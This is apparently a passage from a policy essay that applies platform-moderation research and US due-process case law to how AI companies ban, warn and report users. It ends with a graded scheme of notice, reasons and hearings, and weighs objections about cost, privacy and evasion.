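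Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, propose independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. These bodies would have irrevocable funding, and their members would serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable by the company only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos are recommending their own institution, the Oversight Board, which needs new customers. But they are right that the design matters, and Meta's budget cuts suggest that such bodies should also have a source of money that no single company controls, perhaps a levy on several.

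### What researchers think platforms owe users

Kate Klonick's *The New Governors*, a 2018 article in the Harvard Law Review, gave this field much of its vocabulary. She interviewed people who had built the moderation systems at large platforms and found that those systems had become something like a legal system. Facebook's first moderators relied largely on gut feeling. As the company grew, it wrote detailed internal rules, trained moderators to apply them and sent hard cases up to senior staff and lawyers. Klonick looked for accountability within this private system and did not want the First Amendment to bind platforms.

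In *Digital Constitutionalism*, also from 2018, the Australian law professor Nicolas Suzor assessed the terms of 14 platforms against the rule of law, looking for clear and stable rules, limits on the company's discretion, and a fair process for disputes. The terms mostly protected the companies and left them free to act as they liked. Anthropic's power to ban anyone who "may have violated" its policy would fall well short of these standards.

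The same year, a group of scholars and civil liberties organisations turned similar ideas into a short checklist, the Santa Clara Principles. Twelve companies later endorsed it, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, but their endorsements were not binding.

| Principle | What the 2018 version asks for | Where AI companies stand |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Totals of removals and suspensions, broken down by the rule broken | Anthropic publishes bans, appeals and overturns, but not causes |
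| Notice | The content at issue, the exact rule, how the company detected it and how to appeal | Users report notices that give a broad category or just the usage policy |
| Appeal | A human reviewer who took no part in the first decision, a chance to add information, and reasons | Both large providers take written appeals, but Anthropic does not promise a fresh reviewer |

Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, thinks voluntary standards are not enough. In *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2021), he treats platforms as private courthouses and argues that government should set minimum procedures for them. Consumer finance offers a model. For half a century, US federal law has given credit card companies 30 days to acknowledge a written dispute over a charge and at most 90 to resolve it, and has barred them from collecting the disputed sum in the meantime.

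A similar deadline would be easy to write for AI companies. Suspending the penalty during the dispute would be harder, because restoring a suspected malware author's access for 90 days puts other people at risk, while a bank that waits risks only money.

### Appeals or audits

Evelyn Douek of Stanford thinks that much of the effort put into platform appeals is misdirected. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Harvard Law Review, 2022), she argues against treating moderation as a series of rulings on individual posts, with appeals to correct the mistakes. Platforms make millions of decisions a day, mostly with software. The choices that matter most come earlier, such as how sensitive to make a classifier, or whether to err towards removing too much or too little. An appeal over one post doesn't review those choices, and people who appeal are not typical of those affected.

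She wants regulators to require companies to keep enforcement staff separate from those responsible for growth or government relations, and to publish plans that outsiders can check. The separation is meant to prevent the kind of interference alleged at OpenAI, where the public relations team is said to have overruled investigators before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI denies this. The July tests of political refusals also support her view, because a user who sees one refusal cannot detect a pattern that emerges only from comparing many prompts.

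Users can win their individual appeals without the platform correcting the error behind the removals, as a case from Colombia shows. Meta had put a cartoon about police violence into a bank of forbidden images, and its software removed the cartoon wherever anyone posted it. According to the Board's 2022 decision, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won, yet the image stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Meta has since built a tool to detect when a banked image is matching many posts that break no rules.

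Klonick answered Douek in the same journal with *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, objecting that scholars had been studying moderation as a system for years. There are also practical replies to Douek. In Colombia the appeals did signal a problem, but nobody at Meta was monitoring them for it. Without appeals, nobody outside Anthropic would know that its overturns rose 25-fold in half a year. Bulk corrections also miss people. According to the user in the Baltic states, when OpenAI reversed its mistaken suspensions in June 2026, it left out those who had already lost an appeal.

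The two approaches compete for money and staff. If a company could afford only one, an audit that fixed a bad classifier would probably help more people than a better appeal form. But Anthropic could start cheaply by automatically reviewing a classifier whenever appeals against its bans succeed unusually often.

### What the studies found

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about moderation, 230 of whom had appealed. Many users got no instructions on how to appeal or never received an answer, and some platforms had no review process. Myers West recruited people through a website that collects complaints about takedowns, so the survey shows the kinds of problems users face but does not show how common they are.

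In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed a more typical sample of 907 Reddit users, each of whom had had a post removed by moderators a few hours earlier. Only 18% thought the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Users who had received an explanation or had read the community's rules were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

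In a companion study of 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that people who received explanations for removed posts were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators. The study was observational, and communities that explain removals may differ in other ways. If the result holds for AI companies, an automatic notice that names the rule would provide much of the benefit at almost no cost. The study does not show that software could decide appeals.

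A 2020 online experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues had a more discouraging result. It compared several designs for appealing an automated moderation decision with having no appeal at all. None of the designs made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Many participants used the appeal to object to automated moderation itself.

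Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a set of decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants saw panels of experts as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, which is encouraging for bodies like the Oversight Board. But whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it.

Together these experiments suggest that a company shouldn't expect users to be grateful for a good appeals process. But the experiments measure opinions, and a person who gets an account back benefits whatever they think of the process.

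In the newer study most useful to AI companies, Shubham Atreja and colleagues tested AppealMod, a system they built that asks banned Reddit users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. They ran a four-month randomised experiment in a community of more than 29 million users. Moderators had to look at only 30% of the appeals but granted about as many as in the control group. It seems that most users who dropped out would have lost anyway.

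If Anthropic achieved the same reduction, its reviewers would have about 660 appeals a day instead of 2,200. At ten minutes each, those would take 14 people to review. But the extra questions could also put off honest people who write badly or in a second language, which was the Supreme Court's worry about written appeals in *Goldberg*. A volunteer moderator's ban from one forum also harms a user less than losing a paid tool, so the results might differ.

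### What changes when the service is a chatbot

Much of the Board's method depends on posts being public. It prints the disputed words and invites comments, and it received 9,666 in the Trump case. That could not be done with a private chat with an AI model about suicide or a client's network. An outside reviewer would need the user's consent and would have to publish a summary with the details removed. The reviewer may also have difficulty getting the chats, since platforms have rarely sent Appeals Centre Europe the content behind account suspensions.

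Privacy also changes the argument for restoring an account. Part of the argument for restoring a politician's account is that other people have a right to hear him, but almost nobody has an interest in reading a programmer's prompts. The programmer's reasons for appealing are their work, the money they have already paid and their access to information. Free speech standards are therefore a less natural source of rules for AI bans than they were for Facebook, except where the company bans someone for the views in their questions.

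Other users also don't see when someone is banned from a chatbot. Trump's followers noticed at once when he stopped posting, and journalists asked why. Jhaver and colleagues found in 2024, from 85.5 million posts in two Reddit communities, that users who saw explanations for the removal of other people's posts became more active than similar users who did not. Claude users never see each other's warnings, so they can learn what the company prohibits only if it publishes examples, such as anonymised accounts of a chat it considered needlessly cruel and one it did not.

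AI companies have better evidence than social media platforms in one way, because they hold the entire conversation and can easily quote the offending message. The company and the user will seldom disagree about what was typed, unless someone else was using the account, but they will disagree about why. A security tester's letter of consent, for example, is in an email that no classifier can read, so the chance to add context matters more here than it did for Facebook's satirists. The tester also needs to see the log, which Anthropic may withhold.

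The largest difference between Facebook and an AI company is that the AI company's model writes half of the exchange. Facebook ranks posts, and critics have long argued that its ranking rewards provocation. The Board asked whether Facebook's design had amplified Trump's posts. When the company declined to answer, the Board wrote that it could not easily judge whether milder measures would have been enough. By contrast, a novelist's scene may have turned violent because Claude suggested it, and according to Doe's complaint, GPT-4o wrote the reports that her stalker sent to her family.

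When an AI company reviews a ban over a conversation with its model, it is partly judging its own product, and it has a reason to blame the user. A fair reviewer would read both the user's messages and the model's replies, and ask who introduced the idea and whether the user would have stopped if the model had refused. Facebook could not have stopped Trump from writing his statement, but an AI company can often train its model to refuse the next such request and leave the account open.

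## How much process each kind of restriction calls for

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability payments, set the standard test American courts use to decide how much procedure a person should get when they stand to lose something. The test binds only governments, but an AI company could use it to decide how carefully to handle a refused answer, a ban or a report to the police.

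### The balancing test

George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a strained back. A few years later, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted two doctors and wrote that his disability seemed to have ended. It offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence that he was disabled. The agency stopped the payments. Eldridge could have asked it to reconsider, but he sued instead, arguing that *Goldberg* entitled him to an oral hearing first, and two lower courts agreed.

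The justices ruled against him by six votes to two. They told courts to weigh

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far additional safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that those safeguards would take.

Eldridge's interest was serious, since a claimant could wait more than a year for a final decision. But a disabled worker was more likely than a welfare recipient to have other income, because disability benefits did not depend on need. The risk of error seemed modest because the question was mostly medical and doctors can explain their findings well in writing. The justices also expected nearly everyone to demand a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

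Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appeals at one stage succeeded. The overall reversal rate was 3.3%. The U.S. Supreme Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence throughout the process, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless. Anthropic's reversal rates should be read with the same caution. If a security tester wins an appeal by submitting a client's letter of consent, Anthropic's classifier may still have classified the chat correctly based on the information available before the appeal.

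Before Eldridge lost his benefits in *Mathews*, which lawyers usually treat as a retreat from *Goldberg*, the agency gave him its reasons, a summary of its evidence and time to answer in writing, and a representative could have read his whole file. Anthropic does not promise its users any of this before a ban.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. The majority fitted procedure to "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An AI company that did the same would choose a procedure for each type of restriction, so a sole trader whose livelihood depended on an account would get the same procedure as a hobbyist.

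### Towed cars and parking tickets

The federal judge Richard Posner turned the test into something close to arithmetic. Posner (1982), in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, described the benefit of a safeguard as the value of what a person might lose, multiplied by the probability of losing it through an error. In shorthand, a safeguard is due when

p × V > C

where p is the fall in the probability of error, V is the value at stake and C is the cost of the safeguard. Posner warned that "Quantification will rarely be possible", but thought the formula helped people to think.

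Milwaukee towed illegally parked cars without telling the owners first. An owner normally lost the car for a few hours, and police are seldom wrong about whether a car is illegally parked. Most importantly, a warning would have made towing impossible, because the owner would have moved the car. The court allowed the practice on the understanding that the city would post a notice within 24 hours and offer a hearing within one business day.

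Other courts have accepted similar delays. In *Cokinos v. District of Columbia* the owner could have had a hearing within 16 hours, and in *De Franks v. Mayor and City Council of Ocean City* the city promised one within 24 hours of a request. The U.S. Supreme Court later accepted a 30-day wait in Los Angeles, but that owner already had his car back and was waiting only for a refund. A banned AI user has no account while appealing, so the cases with waits of a day or two are closer precedents.

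The towing argument against advance notice applies well to some AI bans. A fraudster who learned on Monday that his account would close on Friday could spend the week finishing his phishing emails. The argument is weak for a novelist, who has no harmful work to finish before the ban.

In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, a later case about parking tickets, Posner (1997) put numbers into the formula. The city issued 4 million tickets a year. Drivers contested 5% of them, a third of those in person, and some wanted the officer who wrote the ticket to attend. Posner estimated that having officers attend would take 134,000 hours of police time a year, the work of 67 full-time officers. The average fine was $55, so if the officer's presence cut the chance of a wrong verdict from 5% to 2.5%, it would be worth $1.38 to each driver.

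The drivers also complained that the city's revenue director could dismiss the hearing officers at will. Posner accepted the arrangement because the officers had no quotas and no share of the fines, and a driver could lose at most $100. But he gave the city no credit for letting drivers appeal in court, calling that remedy illusory because filing a case cost $200.

An AI company's reviewers also work for one side of the dispute, and the company may have a financial reason to go easy on large customers. Customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Losing a subscriber who pays $20 a month, by contrast, costs a company almost nothing. One simple precaution would be to hide from reviewers how much the customer pays.

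### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, and 1% of them, or 100,000, break its rules. Its classifier catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other accounts. If the provider bans every flagged account, it makes 90,000 correct bans and 49,500 wrong ones. About 35% of the bans are wrong, even though the classifier clears 99.5% of the accounts that follow the rules.

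Now suppose a person checks each flagged account before the ban, at $5 a case, or $697,500 altogether. The reviewers spot 80% of the mistakes, which saves 39,600 innocent users. They also wrongly clear 5% of the violators, so 4,500 of them keep their accounts. The review is worth having if

39,600 × V > $697,500 + 4,500 × H

where V is the value of access to an innocent user and H is the harm that a cleared violator goes on to do.

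If the average cleared violator does $100 of harm, which might be about right for spam, the review is worthwhile when access is worth more than about $29. A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, so most subscribers would be well above that threshold. At $240, the review remains worthwhile until the average harm reaches nearly $2,000. Waiting for appeals would be much cheaper, but if only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed, reviewers would clear 3,960 of them instead of 39,600.

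If H is $1 million, access has to be worth about $114,000, and almost nobody's access is worth that much. Nearly all of that figure comes from violators the reviewers miss, so a cheaper review would hardly help. The reviewers would have to be more accurate, which takes time and usually requires hearing from the user.

That result also assumes that 100,000 users are each capable of doing $1 million of harm, which is surely far too many. If one user in 100,000 were that dangerous, the same classifier would flag 90 dangerous people and about 50,000 innocent ones. A review would then be worth its cost for anyone whose access was worth more than about $119. So the case for a hearing gets stronger when the danger is grave but rare, because almost everyone flagged is innocent.

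The company should still suspend the accounts first and hear the users soon afterwards. Losing a $20 monthly subscription for two days costs an innocent user about $1.33, or roughly $67,000 for all 50,000 innocent users, while a single attack in those two days would cost $1 million.

Even with better numbers, the formula would favour people with money because it measures V in dollars. *Goldberg*, by contrast, looked at need and so gave the most procedure to the poorest people. A student on a free plan may depend on a chatbot more than a banker on a paid plan does. Taken literally, the formula also gives no protection to someone whose access is worth $10.

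*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) offers a way to limit the balancing. In its example of account suspension, a typical system adds up signals such as repeated flags, resemblance to known abuse and a high confidence score, and disables the account if the total passes a threshold. Lavi argues that certain conditions, such as having checked the context, must hold before the account is disabled, however high the total. If one of them fails, the system should pass the case to a person or ask the user for information. Lavi proves that in a system that only adds up scores, enough bad signals can always outweigh a missing condition, so the condition has to be able to block the decision by itself.

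Lavi does not settle which conditions should have this status. *Mathews* suggests one by describing the essence of due process as notice of the case against a person and an "opportunity to meet it". A company could treat notice and a chance to reply as a minimum for every ban, and use the arithmetic to decide the rest, such as whether the hearing comes before or after the ban and how thorough it is.

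### The earlier cases side by side

| Case | Restriction | Notice | Reasons | Hearing | Reviewer | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* | End of welfare payments | Before | Detailed | Oral, before | An official with no part in the decision | Constitution |
| *Mathews* | End of disability payments | Before | Yes, with a summary of the evidence | In writing before, oral after | State agency, then an administrative judge | Constitution |
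| *Memphis Light* | Utility cutoff | Before, with how to dispute the bill | Unpaid bill | Informal meeting, before | An employee able to correct the bill | Constitution |
| *Sutton* | Towing | By post within a day | Not discussed | Within one business day | City attorney's office, then a court | Constitution |
| *Pinsker* | Refusal of membership | Before the decision | The charge | In writing or in person | The society itself | California common law |
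| Facebook in Germany | Account block | Before | Yes | A reply, then a new decision | Facebook | Law on unfair contract terms |
| *Doe*, as she alleges | ChatGPT ban | By email, the same day | A category only | Written appeal, after | OpenAI | OpenAI's own rules |
| Ordinary Claude ban | Loss of account | No warning required | No promise to show the messages | Written appeal, after | Anthropic's Safeguards team | Anthropic's own rules |
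| Refusal of Mythos access | Loss of a capability | By email | None promised | None, but users may reapply | Anthropic | Anthropic's own rules |
| June 2026 order, for customers | Loss of two models | None from the government | None | None | None | Constitution, never tested |

Organizations often review their own decisions even where the law requires fair process. The orthodontists judged Pinsker's application themselves, and the German court let Facebook reconsider its own blocks. AI companies are more unusual in how little they say about what each person is accused of, which they could correct without setting up a tribunal.

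### A graded scheme

The arithmetic and the minimum together suggest something like the following.

| Restriction | Notice | Reasons | Chance to respond | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused or weakened answer | On screen at once | The kind of safeguard | A button to report a mistake | Software, with staff sampling the reports |
| Warning | At once | The rule and the message | A written reply, kept on file | Software at first, then a person if the warning counts towards a ban |
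| Identity or age check | Before the restriction | What the user must prove | Other documents | A person, if the documents fail |
| Withdrawal of special access | Before, except in emergencies | The requirement or the concern | A written reply | A person |
| Ban on an ordinary charge | A few days before, with reduced access meanwhile | The rule and the messages | A written reply before the ban | A person who did not make the first decision |
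| Ban on a grave charge | The same day | The rule, and the messages where safe | Within two working days | Two people before any restoration |
| Report to the police | Delayed, perhaps by six months | That the report happened | A correction to the company's record | Two trained reviewers beforehand |

Most users lose only a few minutes when a model refuses to answer, which is too little to justify a hearing, but showing a message on the screen takes almost no effort. Anthropic accepted the need for such a message after the outcry over Fable 5, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Douek's preference for checking whole systems over hearing individual complaints also makes the most sense for refusals.

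Anthropic lists repeated violations among its reasons for a ban, so a mistaken warning can become evidence for one months later. Users should be able to reply to a warning while they still remember the conversation. The company needs to read the reply only if it later considers a ban.

Identity checks can lead to bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that people complained in October that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. Anthropic closes accounts opened from unsupported locations, but a passport shows citizenship, not residence. A Russian living in Berlin could prove residence with a permit if the company said that location was the problem.

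Members of special access programmes have particularly weak protection, because Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to end a customer's access "with notice, if any". The company should explain its concern and wait for an answer before ending a member's access, unless the member seems to be attacking someone.

For ordinary bans, the worked example supports having a person check before the account closes. Anthropic's usage policy already requires such checks from its customers. An employer who uses Claude to recommend dismissing someone must have a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation review it first, and must tell the employee that AI was involved. The same applies to a university that uses Claude to recommend suspending a student. Anthropic waives the human check for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.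 It could similarly let software grant ordinary appeals but allow only a person to refuse them.

Review has become more valuable since November 2026, when Anthropic lowered its standard for action from learning of a violation to suspecting one. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination for Policy Violations* tracks the earlier wording.

Naming the rule at issue should be easy. Anthropic describes its classifiers as versions of Claude that each detect a specific type of harm, so the company knows which rule applies when one flags a message.

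When the accusation is serious, the second reviewer checks complaints from outsiders as well as the flagged messages before the company restores the account, to protect people like the woman in *Doe*.

Reports to the police need the most care beforehand because the user can't take part. OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to the lawsuit that Michigan Public (2026) covered. A category like that gives the police very little information, so two reviewers should read the chats and write down why they think the threat is or isn't real. This record would also help settle later disputes about who made the decision.

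A scheme like this needs agreement on which violations are grave. After the June shutdown, Anthropic invited other developers to join a shared framework for jailbreaks, according to TheStreet (2026). If companies also published a severity scale for other violations, users could know in advance what treatment to expect.

### Objections

People who enforce these rules worry that explaining bans helps violators evade them. Suppose that, in the worked example, explanations reduce the classifier's catch rate from 90% to 85%. For violators who do $100 of harm, the value of access at which explained and reviewed bans become worthwhile rises from about $29 to $40, which is still low. For violators who do $1 million of harm, it doubles to about $234,000. Companies should therefore explain ordinary bans fully and withhold more about grave ones.

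Showing users their own messages reveals less than it seems to, since they wrote them. But a determined attacker could open hundreds of accounts and use the notices to work out exactly what triggers a restriction. One possible remedy comes from *Mathews*, where the U.S. Supreme Court noted that claimants could not read the medical reports in their own files, but that a representative, even a friend, could. An attacker's friend would pass on the details, so an AI company would need vetted advocates who could see the evidence and argue against it without revealing them. That would be too expensive for most bans. Without an advocate, an innocent chemist accused of weapons work would have to respond without seeing all the evidence, which is hard to avoid.

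If half of the 90,000 violators in the example were bots with fake accounts that appealed automatically, reviewing their appeals would cost $225,000 and delay everyone else. The company could group linked accounts into one case and exclude bulk spam from individual notices, as the EU does. It could also ask appellants for proof of identity or a small deposit, refundable if they won. Posner's point about the $200 fee applies here, and a deposit larger than a month's subscription would put off many people with good cases. An identity check would exclude some innocent people who have no identity documents.

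The cost of review depends mostly on whether a company checks every ban or waits for an appeal. At $5 per review, checking all of Anthropic's bans from early 2026 would cost $57 million, while reading only the appeals would cost about $2 million. A company that found the first figure too high could start with paying customers and business accounts, though this would leave out many people who can least afford to switch services.

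Privacy is a stronger objection to reviewing accounts before a ban than to hearing appeals. In the worked example, company staff would open the chats of 49,500 people who had done nothing wrong and had not asked for a review. The dollar figures don't include this loss of privacy. Some of these users would rather lose an account than have a stranger read what they wrote about their marriage. A company could limit reviewers to the flagged messages and the few around them, log every access, and let users choose an automated second check instead.

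Some customers can no longer keep everything private. Anthropic may retain and review what customers type into models it designates as "covered", even if it had promised to keep nothing. Weak appeals processes also harm privacy. In *What is the logic behind the account suspension?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people posted what look like case codes and asked someone to check them. They were told that nobody could safely review appeals in public.

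Small companies would find it harder to provide hearings than to pay for reviews. A provider with 10,000 accounts and the same classifier would flag about 140 people, and reviewing them would cost $700. But a hearing within two working days requires staff to be available all year, and few small companies employ anyone who can tell a vaccine researcher from someone planning a poisoning. The EU exempts small platforms from its rules on complaints, and a law on AI bans could do the same while keeping the duty to give reasons. Someone wrongly banned by an exempt company would then get an explanation but no hearing, though they might find a replacement more easily, since small providers often run open-weight models that other companies also offer. Small providers could also pay a shared body to hear their serious cases.
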